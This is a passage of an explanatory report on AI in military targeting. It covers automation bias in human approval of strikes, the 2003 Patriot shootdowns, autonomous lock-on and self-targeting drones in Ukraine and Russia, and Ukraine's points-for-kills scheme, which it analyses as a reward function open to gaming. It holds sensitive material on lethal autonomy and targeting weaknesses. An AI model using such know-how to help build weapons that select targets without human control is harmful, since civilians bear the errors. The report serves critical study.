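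The word "rejected" may be too strong, because the crew may have misread the display rather than decided to distrust it. The US Navy's inquiry that year found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew had reported it descending. The lesson for anyone who relies on human approval is much the same, since the correct information was in the system and the people in charge acted against it.

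In 2003 the problem was too much trust in the machine rather than too little. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents, which killed three people in total, in which the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and its means of telling friend from foe went wrong. Established practice was to favour the automatic settings. Telling operators to trust the machine might have saved the airliner but would have made the Patriot accidents more likely, and telling them to trust their own judgment would have had the opposite effects.

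A more useful rule would treat the two kinds of advice differently. If the brigade rejects a correct report that a truck is a launcher, it loses a target that it may find again the next day, but if it rejects a correct report that a family is in the packing shed, the family dies. A force could therefore halt a strike on any credible warning of civilians until someone had checked it, and require separate evidence before striking a target identified by a machine. This rule has risks, because a launcher that escapes can kill people too, and a ship under attack may have no time to check. Those risks seem low for a truck parked on a farm.

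### Independent verification and training

The best-supported remedy is to make people check the evidence themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage users to think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations are less reliable, because ones that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

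This complicates the Israeli finding that more detail removed the soldiers' aversion to software. *Black Box Warfare* says in its abstract that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation, and they may well help. But a higher approval rate is an improvement only if the additional approvals are right. The three true sentences about the farmer's truck were an explanation, and they would have made an officer more willing to strike it. A better test would be to plant errors in some recommendations and count how many errors the soldiers found with and without the explanation.

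As at Minab, a second review adds little unless it uses a different source. In the first example, the better reviewers let 20 errors through. An equally good second team with its own source would catch 16 of them, while a team that read the same records could easily miss all 20. Either team would double the hours of work, which would be hard to sustain at 1,000 nominations a day.

One easy measure is to have reviewers look at the footage and record a judgment before they see the machine's label. Participants in the aircraft test did this and still changed right answers to wrong ones, so it does not eliminate overtrust. However, an investigator could later use the recorded judgment to tell whether a reviewer had honestly misread the footage or deferred to the machine.

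There is less evidence that training helps. The West Point results are encouraging, but they can't separate the effect of training from other ways in which cadets are distinctive. Researchers could give the training to a randomly chosen half of a group of officers, then test the whole group on realistic files several months later. The study should include serving intelligence analysts and older officers, whose habits may differ from those of people in their early twenties.

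### Does approval amount to control?

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment, Human Rights Watch and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

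The experiments partly support that testimony. They count against the idea that soldiers always approve a machine's output without question, since the Israeli personnel were reluctant to rely on it and the Australian cadets seem to have ignored it. The drone simulation also shows that people can do worse because of a machine's advice even when they make every final decision.

An officer can also approve a strike without making the judgment the law requires. The law of war forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support software can reduce this judgment to a calculation. For example, if the software estimates that a strike on a truck would kill three civilians and the commander's limit is five, an officer who only confirms that three is less than five has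 not considered whether destroying that truck justifies three deaths. Dorsey also objects to the common assumption that errors in such software are not critical because a person will correct them.

Shereshevsky raises a problem that would remain even if reviewers caught every error. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back, sometimes only because they could not find or process more targets. He illustrates the problem by comparing a traditional process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 in a day. He and Yuval Shany have explored presuming an AI-assisted strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. He accepts that this could tempt an enemy to place its forces among civilians, and that nobody yet knows whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less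 without AI.

In the example of 1,000 nominations, perfect reviewers would remove the 100 wrong targets and pass the other 900. Even if each of those 900 strikes were lawful, someone would still have to decide whether to carry out all of them. A reviewer who has five minutes per file and is assigned to find mistakes cannot make that decision.

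## Weapon guidance and drones that finish an attack alone

Once an officer approves a strike, the weapon still has to reach the target. CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Pilots steer most of these drones by live video, and both armies jam the radio link that carries it. Developers have responded with drones that can finish an attack after the link fails.

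### Holding on to a target

Terminal guidance means steering a weapon through the last part of its flight. In the kind now common in Ukraine, a pilot flies the drone until the target appears on the screen, marks it and hands control to onboard software, which follows the marked object from one video frame to the next and steers the drone towards it.

Chivers (2025), writing in The New York Times Magazine, describes such an attack near the village of Borysivka. Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones sent against a drone team in some warehouses. A Ukrainian pilot known as Lipa tried again with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Lipa and his navigator checked the building against a map, locked the drone on to it and released control. The drone lost its signal on the way down but still hit the building.

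Lipa chose the building, and the software chose only the path to it. Other drones reportedly decide more:

| What a person chooses | What the software chooses | Reported example |
|---|---|---|
| One object on the screen | The path to it | Ukraine's Bumblebee |
| One site | The object to hit there | Russian drones sent at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia |
| A route and a type of target | Which object of that type to hit | Russia's V2U |
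| An area | Anything it detects there | A Ukrainian test in 2024 |

Under Directive 3000.09, the Bumblebee's attack would be semi-autonomous, while a drone that picks its own target when given only a target type or an area would be autonomous.

A drone that only follows a marked object can still end up at the wrong one. The software in Russia's cheap Molniya drone follows a moving shape that stands out from its background but doesn't identify the shape as a tank, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026). If another vehicle crosses in front of the marked one, the drone could follow that vehicle instead.

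Public tests give little evidence of how often this happens. Chivers watched a drone with a guidance module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics chase a car for half an hour, and the driver never got away. But the car was on open farmland in daylight, with no traffic or parked vehicles to interfere with the tracking.

### What Ukraine and Russia use in 2026

Ukrainian units use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, and successful AI-guided strikes have risen tenfold since January, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. The ministry did not say how many strikes this represents. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who said that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most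 of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet comes from the same company as the Bumblebee.

Accuracy figures are harder to find. According to a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, over 70 percent of its attacks with autonomous guidance are direct hits. A "direct hit" means only that the drone struck the object it was following, so hitting the wrong truck would count. Soldiers who work with AI-guided weapons told Chivers that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than drones flown by skilled pilots.

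The Ukrainian ministry gave drones from seven manufacturers the same test. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, pick up a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven passed by hitting it at least twice in three attempts. That is a low bar, because a drone that hits half the time would have a 50% chance of passing. The ministry's description mentions no civilian vehicles or decoys, so the test doesn't seem to have measured whether a drone can tell one vehicle from another.

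In June, Ukraine's defence minister announced that an interceptor drone had automated 95 percent of an engagement with a Russian Shahed attack drone, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). The figure is the share of the work the software did in one combat trial, not its success rate.

Russia has put lock-on guidance into its cheapest drones. Bondar reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya has it, and that early models cost about $300. Russia launched around 2,200 of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with 400 of the more sophisticated Lancet, which costs about $50,000. Reports that the Lancet uses AI may be unreliable. Its maker publicised a hit on a fast Ukrainian sea drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told CSIS that the flight path looked like a human pilot's.

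Ukrainian military intelligence first publicly described the V2U, a small winged Russian drone, in June 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). V2Us that Ukraine recovered that summer contained mobile-phone modems that could have let an operator intervene. Those recovered in October and November had no communication equipment, Bondar writes, so Ukraine had no control signal to jam.

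In one week in spring 2026, Russia attacked 11 petrol stations in Kharkiv a total of 15 times. The city's mayor said it used V2U drones that recognise petrol stations, and that some drones fell nearby without exploding (Gwara Media's *Russia attacks 11 gas stations in Kharkiv over week, mayor says* (2026)). By September, Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, was saying that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare by adding AI to new Molniya drones as well. He said such a drone can be told to fly in a given direction and attack the first warehouse it detects (Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026)).

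### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

CSIS gives two answers in the same paper on whether anyone has fielded fully autonomous systems. It writes that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" ("edge" means on the drone itself) and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. It later writes that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

The two statements seem to define autonomy differently. CSIS describes a drone with end-to-end autonomy as one that receives a goal and works out the rest, including its route, its target and how to strike. "Fully autonomous" appears to mean only that no operator takes part after launch. A drone that follows a set course and attacks the first warehouse it recognises would therefore be fully autonomous but would not have end-to-end autonomy.

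The evidence that the V2U chooses its own targets is inconclusive. A drone without a radio can't have been steered by an operator, but it could have been flying to fixed coordinates. Bondar cites a case from May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked. However, an operator might have redirected the drones, since V2Us recovered a month or two later still had modems. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* adds that it is unclear what the drones have learned to attack, which makes their targeting hard to assess.

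On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone flying towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reports that investigators found no antennas in the wreckage from this and other attacks in the city, but did find small Nvidia computers whose contents Russia had not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said the code showed which objects the drone had been trained to attack, such as propane tanks. According to Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026), the Molniya flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

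These findings come from one side in the war, but reporters partly corroborated them by photographing the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. If the officials read the code correctly, the drone chose what to hit at a petrol station that a person had selected.

Ukraine may have used drones that found and attacked targets without human control, in a single test. In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a drone company, told New Scientist about the test, which took place near Bakhmut two years earlier. He said ten drones flew to the front, switched to a mode with no video or control link, and searched for targets. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Piloted drones sent afterward reportedly showed that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one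 truck". The account relies on Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones, and nobody seems to have published footage or records.

Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that Ukraine's rules currently forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human still decides on each strike. But Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine was testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. The ministry's statement may cover only normal operations, not tests.

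Bondar said in March 2025 that "killer robots" were not deployed in Ukraine (GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). That is probably no longer true, because Russia has very likely used drones in 2026 that select what they strike. Nobody has shown that either side has a drone that can plan a whole mission.

### The last minute of an attack

People can have hours or days to find an error in a target list before anyone acts on it, but only seconds to find one in the last part of a drone's flight. NORDA's first modules could take control of a drone 400 metres from its target, and by summer 2025 they could do so from 2,000 metres. A drone flying at 110 kilometres per hour covers the longer distance in about 65 seconds.

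If the brigade's pilot marks the farmer's parked truck from two kilometres away, a child who leaves a house 90 metres from the truck at that moment could be standing beside it when the drone arrives. The pilot can turn the drone aside if the link holds, as NORDA's test pilot did each time he chased the car, but nobody can if jamming has cut it. Locking on from further away helps against jammers but leaves more time for the scene to change.

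Like an artillery shell, a drone that searches for its own target cannot be called back, but it also selects a target after the last person has looked. If it flies 50 kilometres at 100 kilometres per hour, the operator's information is half an hour old when it arrives. By then, a column of army trucks may have left and a food convoy may be parked in its place. Blanchard and Bruun point out that users of such weapons have to judge the likely effects beforehand, and that some uncertainty always remains.

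Surrender is even harder for a drone to recognize. The law of war forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, but software that only follows a human shape will keep following a soldier who raises his hands. Developers could train a drone to turn away from raised hands, or from a child near a truck, and this would save some lives. However, a wounded soldier lying still looks much like one taking cover, and telling them apart may require knowing what happened before the drone arrived.

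At Zaporizhzhia, the software made a simpler mistake. It failed to avoid a wall, and this reliability failure killed three people. But if the drone had worked perfectly, it would have flown into propane tanks at a petrol station in a city. According to Kramer, local air-defence officials say that Russia has aimed these drones at pumps and tanks as well as military recruitment centres. The people who chose such targets are more to blame than the software error.

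### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Automated weapons killed people by mistake long before drones could recognise targets such as fuel tanks. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within 11 days.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's software used the movement of a radar track as a proxy for what the object was, and the Tornado's descent matched its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, did not register. The battery's crew believed a missile was coming at them, had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the criteria were too broad for the threat Iraq posed, and that the crew's training had stressed quick reactions over spotting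 false alarms.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The officer did not mean to order a shot, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

The Tornado and the F/A-18 were both lost, although a person approved the shot at the Tornado and the software fired at the F/A-18 without a separate order. Human approval did not prevent the loss of the Tornado because that person relied on the same wrong label that the software would have acted on by itself.

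The conditions also made false alarms likely. In a review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every real missile, so even very rare misreadings could produce as many false targets as real ones. The board recommended more human oversight and control.

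Patriot crews had a strong reason to rely on automation, since a ballistic missile can arrive before people have time to discuss a response. That reason does not apply to a drone attacking a parked truck, although it might apply to one chasing a launcher that is about to fire.

### One fault in many drones

A guidance error that sends one drone into the wrong truck does less harm than an error in a target list, which can send weapons to hundreds of wrong places. But drones of one type run the same software, so a fault in it can recur in any of them under the same conditions.

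Ten thousand Hornets in three months is about 110 a day. Suppose an update causes the software to mistake a civilian bus for an army truck in one attack out of 50, and developers need two weeks to notice. Ukraine would launch about 1,540 drones in that time, and about 31 would attack buses. Each crew would see at most one or two of these attacks and might assume they were bad luck.

Updates can also remove faults quickly. Bumblebee's developers collected data from combat flights and sent out improved software that crews downloaded at the front, and pilots told Chivers that the drone got steadily better. Fixing faults this way depends on someone seeing what went wrong. At Borysivka, a second drone filmed the strike. A drone with no link sends nothing back, so unless another aircraft is watching, its developers may learn only that it didn't return.

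### The case for autonomy

Jamming is the best-documented reason for letting drones finish an attack alone. At Borysivka, a drone that could do this succeeded after two piloted drones had failed. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* lists navigation over the last stretch of a flight among the functions that AI significantly improves.

When jamming is common, lock-on can be the better choice even if skilled pilots aim more accurately. Suppose a pilot hits 80 percent of targets with a clear link and none without one, while lock-on hits 70 percent either way. If jamming breaks half of all links, the pilot's rate falls to 40 percent. If it breaks only one in ten, the pilot hits 72 percent, slightly more than lock-on.

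Autonomy can also protect drone crews. Pilots have become prime targets, and a single strike by a piloted drone can require three to six people, according to CSIS. A drone that needs no link lets the crew stay further back. Remote control over the internet can do this too, but only while the connection lasts. One Bumblebee drone hit a Russian van while its pilots were some 300 miles away.

Whether the drone aims better depends on what it replaces. The founder of X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, told Chivers that a long-range drone could fly 500 kilometres and narrowly miss, and that software trained on oil tanks now corrects the error. According to Kramer, some experts go further and argue that future weapons should be required to have AI, since a shell or an unguided bomb cannot detect what it is about to hit. The argument is good if the software can call off an attack, but a drone that uses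 its camera only to find something to hit protects bystanders much less.

Most of this evidence concerns drones whose targets people had already chosen, so it supports letting a drone finish an attack on the building Lipa marked much more strongly than it supports letting a drone choose the building.

### The case for prohibition

Peter Asaro of the Stop Killer Robots campaign calls the autonomous selection of targets "a moral line that should not be crossed". He thinks a program that applies rules to sensor data should not decide who lives or dies. No published test shows that a drone can tell soldiers from civilians as well as soldiers can. Such evidence would matter to someone who cares only about the number of deaths, who could argue that a reliable machine is better than a careless soldier.

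In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and for strict limits on the rest. This is somewhat narrower than the position Kramer reports, which is opposition to AI weapons without a human in the loop.

Kokhanovskyy's test is the clearest evidence for such a ban. A drone that attacks everything it sees doesn't distinguish a fighter from a medic or a farmer, so its users have to be certain that only fighters are in the area. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia are weaker evidence, because Russia could have sent a piloted drone to the same petrol station and has killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians in other kinds of strikes.

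Opponents of a ban argue that rivals will not comply with it. Schmidt, who wants people to make the final decision, has said that Russia and China have no doctrine requiring this. CSIS warns that Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. But it proposes that American forces catch up in training and exercises, which would not require letting a drone choose whom to kill.

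A rule like the Red Cross's would preserve most of the proven benefit, because a drone could still finish an attack on a vehicle that a person had marked. But the rule would be difficult to enforce. X-Drone began with oil tanks as targets and has since built small drones that its founder says can attack soldiers with or without a person's involvement. He said a pilot can normally call off an attack, but the drones could hunt alone if the link fails. An inspector who took apart one of these drones might find the same camera and computer as in a drone that turns back when it loses its link.

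## Damage assessment and Ukraine's points for confirmed hits

Damage assessment is the judgment after a strike of what it hit, what effect it had and whom it harmed. A drone that has lost its radio link can't report what it hit, so someone has to find out another way. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* gives damage assessment the narrower purpose of deciding whether to attack again. But staff also rely on the assessment later to plan other strikes and to judge or retrain the software that proposed the target.

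Suppose the brigade has fired a missile at the farmer's truck. The assessment has to answer four questions, which need different evidence:

| Question | Evidence that could answer it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the missile hit the truck? | Video from a second drone | Whether to fire again |
| Can the truck still drive? | A closer look, or an hour of watching | Whether to fire again |
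| Was it a rocket launcher? | Clear images of the load, or an inspection on the ground | Whether the software was right |
| Who died? | Names, relatives, hospital and burial records | Condolences, legal duties and the count of civilian deaths |

The crew needs the first two answers within minutes and usually gets them. The other two can take weeks, but the brigade can move on to the next target without waiting for them.

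### What software can see after a strike

Automated damage assessment usually compares images taken before and after a strike. A program lines up the two images, looks for differences and grades each building, for example as "undamaged", "damaged" or "destroyed". Developers train it on pairs of images that people have already graded. This method suits large, visible damage and can save analysts from opening the images of every site on a long list. Maven includes tools for damage assessment, according to Defense One, but no military seems to have published error rates for such tools.

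Overhead images cannot show everything about a strike. A missile can leave a small hole in a roof and kill everyone in the room below, while a collapsed roof can hide an intact basement. Cloud can hide the site, and relatives may have carried away the dead before a satellite passes over. Most importantly, grading a truck "destroyed" is no evidence that it was a launcher. Even if a program graded a thousand wrecks perfectly, its grades would not show how many had been lawful targets.

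### Points for hits on video

Ukraine has tied damage assessment to supplies. Its "Army of Drones: Bonus" scheme, or ePoints, began as a trial in 2024. A unit that hits a Russian soldier or vehicle uploads the video and receives points, which it spends on drones and other equipment in an online shop run by Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency. About 95 percent of drone units had joined by April 2026, according to Censor.NET's *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026), and the equipment supplements what the state buys centrally. The military has ordered over 500,000 drones through the shop (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*).

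The government now keeps the full list of values secret, The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports. Officials have nonetheless disclosed many of them, and BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025) and NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills* give these:

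| Target | Points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier killed | 2 at first, then 6, and 12 since autumn 2025 | BBC, The Guardian |
| Soldier wounded | 8 | NDTV |
| Drone operator killed | 25 | The Guardian |
| Soldier captured with a drone | 120 | The Guardian |
| Tank damaged | 20 | BBC |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | BBC |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 | BBC |

Destroying a tank originally earned the same number of points as killing 20 soldiers, and now earns the same as killing three or four. The government raised the points for killing soldiers as Russia moved from armoured attacks to attacks by small groups on foot or motorbikes.

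The value of a tank is less certain. In August 2025, a battalion commander told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that a tank was worth only eight points, but *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement* (Petrov) reports that Brave1's director, Andrii Hrytseniuk, has since repeated the figure of 40. The latest change came on 4 December 2026. *В пять раз больше мотивации* (Bondarenko, 2026) reports that small air-defence units will earn five times as much for a jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 drone as for an ordinary Shahed.

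### Who checks the footage

Analysts whom BBC reporters met in Kyiv review the footage, decide whether the target was only hit or destroyed, and award the points. The Washington Post reports that each claim needs at least two videos, typically one from the attacking drone and one from another drone that films the result. This review is more reliable than a unit's own word because the analysts don't belong to the unit or share in its points.

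Ukraine recorded more than 151,200 hits in March 2026, or almost 4,900 a day. At five minutes per claim, reviewing them would take about 50 analysts eight hours a day, every day.

It isn't clear how much of the work of confirming hits is automated. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) says DELTA, the system Ukrainian forces use to share a live picture of the battlefield, verified 130,000 targets in two months. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation alleging “corruption* also mentions DELTA's "mechanisms for verifying" footage, but doesn't describe them. They might only store the videos and catch duplicates. The AI that officials have described in detail finds targets before a strike. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* says it detects 70 percent of them, but doesn't give a rate of false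 alerts.

Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency, responded to a video that accused soldiers of uploading old or AI-generated clips. It found no named authors, no evidence and no trace of the website where soldiers supposedly got the clips. The accusation looks invented, although a scheme that rewards videos gives people a reason to submit old or fake ones.

Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the scheme and later became defence minister, said in April that developers also train AI models on verified strike videos, which form a dataset in DELTA. The ministry's training platform, Avengers Labs, holds five million labelled frames, mostly from DELTA. Britain is considering using the platform's data "for decision support and target identification functions" (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*), so errors in the labels could reach British software.

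A wrongly confirmed kill would not necessarily mislead a detector, because it learns what a tank looks like from a box marked "tank", whether or not the drone hit it. A lack of civilian vehicles in the frames is a more likely problem. The ministry lists tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aircraft among their contents, but no civilian vehicles, though the list may be incomplete. If it is complete, a detector trained only on these frames has had no examples of ambulances from which to learn how they differ from army trucks.

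### Points as a reward function

In machine learning, a reward function scores each outcome, and training pushes the system towards higher scores. Ukraine's points system similarly scores confirmed hits and encourages people to seek higher scores. Like any reward function, it is a proxy for the real goal, and it can encourage the wrong behaviour even if every video is real and every award is correct.

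Suppose a commander wants to stop an assault that Russia is preparing for next week. A drone unit can hunt soldiers in the trenches opposite or supply trucks well behind them. All the figures here are invented except the 12 points:

| | Soldier, 2 km away | Supply truck, 25 km away |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that succeed | 3 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Points per success | 12 | 20 |
| Points per drone launched | 3.6 | 2 |
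| Value to the commander per success | 1 | 10 |
| Value to the commander per drone launched | 0.3 | 1 |

A drone sent after trucks does more than three times as much for the commander but earns only slightly more than half the points. Doubling the points for distant targets would fix this example by raising that drone's average to 4 points.

The points system could lead the army to hunt mostly soldiers even if no pilot ever looked at the score. If a new drone requires three points, a unit that launches 100 drones at soldiers earns enough for 120 more, while a unit that launches 100 at trucks earns enough for only 67. After three rounds, the first unit has 173 drones and the second has 30. Central deliveries of drones soften the effect, but Fedorov described a similar "self-reinforcing cycle" to The Guardian: "The more infantry you kill, the more drones you get to kill more infantry."

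The list's rewards can also affect whether pilots follow the law. Capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one, which gives pilots a good reason to accept a surrender. But The Washington Post describes footage that a Ukrainian brigade submitted in April, in which a soldier notices the drone at the last moment, throws his hands above his head and starts to run. A second video shows his body. He may have been trying to surrender or may only have panicked. Public accounts describe checks on whether the drone hit or destroyed its target, but don't mention whether an analyst would withhold points for an unlawful kill.

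### Has the scheme pulled effort the wrong way?

Some soldiers say Ukraine's points system has distorted how units behave. One told the BBC that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits, and that some attacked vehicles that were already disabled to earn more points. AI researchers call this kind of behavior reward hacking. But a second strike isn't always wasted, because an army can tow away a disabled tank and repair it.

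The most detailed complaint about the points appears in Gusiev's *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering*, which recounts an argument started by Ryan O'Leary, an American who had commanded a company in a Ukrainian brigade. Soon after Fedorov became defence minister, O'Leary wrote that the points gave units a false incentive to chase infantrymen, while Russian drone teams went after vehicles, communications and drone crews 10 to 40 kilometres behind the front. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, replied that infantry made up 39 percent of his units' targets, compared with a planned 30 percent, and that the average hit was only 1.44 kilometres deep.

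Those figures show that what the units did differed from the plan, but Brovdi didn't blame the points. He said that the army corps his units support all ask for strikes on infantry, and that he had too few crews to do more. A reconnaissance officer in O'Leary's old brigade essentially agreed, but added that Russian jamming now stopped most Ukrainian drones from reaching deeper targets. Each of these causes would produce shallow strikes on infantry even if units earned no points for them.

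The national totals also don't settle whether the points scheme shifted attacks from other targets to infantry. Of the 819,737 hits that Ukraine confirmed on video in 2025, almost 240,000, or 29 percent, were on people, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov on results of Drone Army. Bonus* (2026). In March 2026, after the reward for hitting a soldier had doubled, the share was about 23 percent. The scheme covered more kinds of target by then, so the two shares aren't strictly comparable, but they give no sign of a shift toward infantry.

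It is similarly hard to tell how strongly units respond to the points. Drone teams killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024, and The Guardian attributes the increase partly to the higher reward. But the number of units taking part had also risen from 95 to 400 in one month, and Russia was sending more men forward on foot.

In January 2026 President Zelensky said that the "optimal level" of Russian losses was about 50,000 a month. A list that awards many points for soldiers fits that aim, so O'Leary's objection is largely to the strategy. Michael Kofman, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, likewise told The Washington Post that killing infantry would not be enough to win the war. If they are right, the problem is the leadership's aim, which the reward function served as intended.

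The government changed course in January 2026, when Fedorov announced extra points for hits at longer range, to disrupt Russian supplies and reach drone crews. By June, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, said that units had a reason to pursue barracks, infrastructure and trucks more than 100 kilometres from the front, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine ‘E-Points’ System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026). A Ukrainian drone officer agreed that the points were "absolutely" changing what soldiers attacked. Kabachynskyi's *Russian Troops Face “Logistics Lockdown” Under Ukrainian Drone Barrages* reports that the ministry also gave five billion hryvnias ($113 million) for longer-range drones, starting with the units that had the best record of hitting distant targets in the points data. Fedorov said that strikes on Russian logistics had quadrupled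 within months. Better drones probably explain much of that increase, since points alone would not enable a short-range drone to reach a depot 100 kilometres away.

### The defenders' case

Ukraine doesn't have enough drones, so it has to decide which units get them. Without the points scheme, it would probably divide them equally or allocate them by a ministry's guess or a commander's connections. Under the scheme, drones go to units that have shown they can hit targets with them, and those units can choose models their pilots already know. The purchases also show industry what front-line soldiers want, Scott Boston of the RAND Corporation said at a drone summit in Latvia, according to Business Insider.

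The videos also show headquarters which targets units are hitting, how far from the front, and with what equipment, so that the best methods spread, Fedorov told The Guardian. When the point values are wrong, the ministry can change them and units will notice quickly. Few military incentives are so easy to correct. Medals and promotions also reward visible success, but nobody can change the criteria for them in a week.

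Commanders deny that points override orders. Yuriy Fedorenko, who leads the Achilles drone regiment, said his pilots sometimes have orders to destroy low-scoring targets because a battle requires it. Another commander said the competition stops as soon as the Russians attack.

This is a strong case for officials to revise the list often, but the scheme has a weakness in how it treats the lowest-scoring units. In May, a special operations centre of Ukraine's security service earned 101,074 of the 914,101 points awarded, or 11 percent. Some Ukrainian military analysts worry that the scheme deprives weaker units of resources and that these units then give way under pressure, according to *The Slavyansk pincers* (Events in Ukraine, 2025). Units on quiet stretches of the front have few targets to film, even though those stretches must still be held.

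### When the record hides the errors

Ukraine's analysts can usually tell a burning tank from an intact one. Identifying a dead person from the air is much harder, and a mistaken identification can remain uncorrected after the strike.

After the missile hits the farmer's truck, a drone films a burning wreck and a body, and staff write "launcher destroyed, one fighter killed". The program that ranks vehicles by their drivers' behaviour treats this mistake as a correct identification of a launcher crew, so it gives a slightly higher score to the next farmer who drives before dawn and parks in a shed.

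Suppose the same thing happens on a larger scale, where a program nominates 1,000 people and the military strikes all of them. Of those people, 800 are fighters and 200 are civilians. Staff can't identify 150 of the dead civilians and count them as fighters. They never resolve the claims about another 30 and leave those cases out. They confirm the remaining 20 as mistakes.

| | In truth | In the record |
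|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 800 | 950 |
| Civilians | 200 | 20 |
| Left out | 0 | 30 |
| Measured accuracy | 80% | 98% |

Suppose the developers build a perfect program, which would have picked the 800 fighters and none of the civilians, and test it on the 970 cases in the record. Its output matches the record for the 800 fighters and the 20 confirmed mistakes, but not for the 150 civilians whom the record lists as fighters. It scores 820 out of 970, or 85 percent, while the old program, which nominated everyone, scores 98 percent, so developers who trusted the record would reject the perfect program.

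This example only requires staff to have a habit about what to write when they don't know, and nobody has to lie. The Pentagon's review of the strike near Barisha kept the troops' judgment that the men in the van were combatants. The department had published no findings on the Minab school by late October 2026. Once the Israeli military reportedly stopped assessing strikes on junior militants, Lavender's errors about them would not have entered any record.

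An easy partial remedy is for staff to write "unknown" for the 180 people they could not identify or had not investigated. The record would then show that the program's accuracy was somewhere between 80 and 98 percent. In practice, the range would be wider, because staff would also fail to identify many of the fighters. Investigators could narrow it by closely examining a random sample of the unknowns. This takes far less work than investigating every death, and random selection prevents anyone from deliberately leaving out embarrassing cases.

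### US tracking of civilian harm

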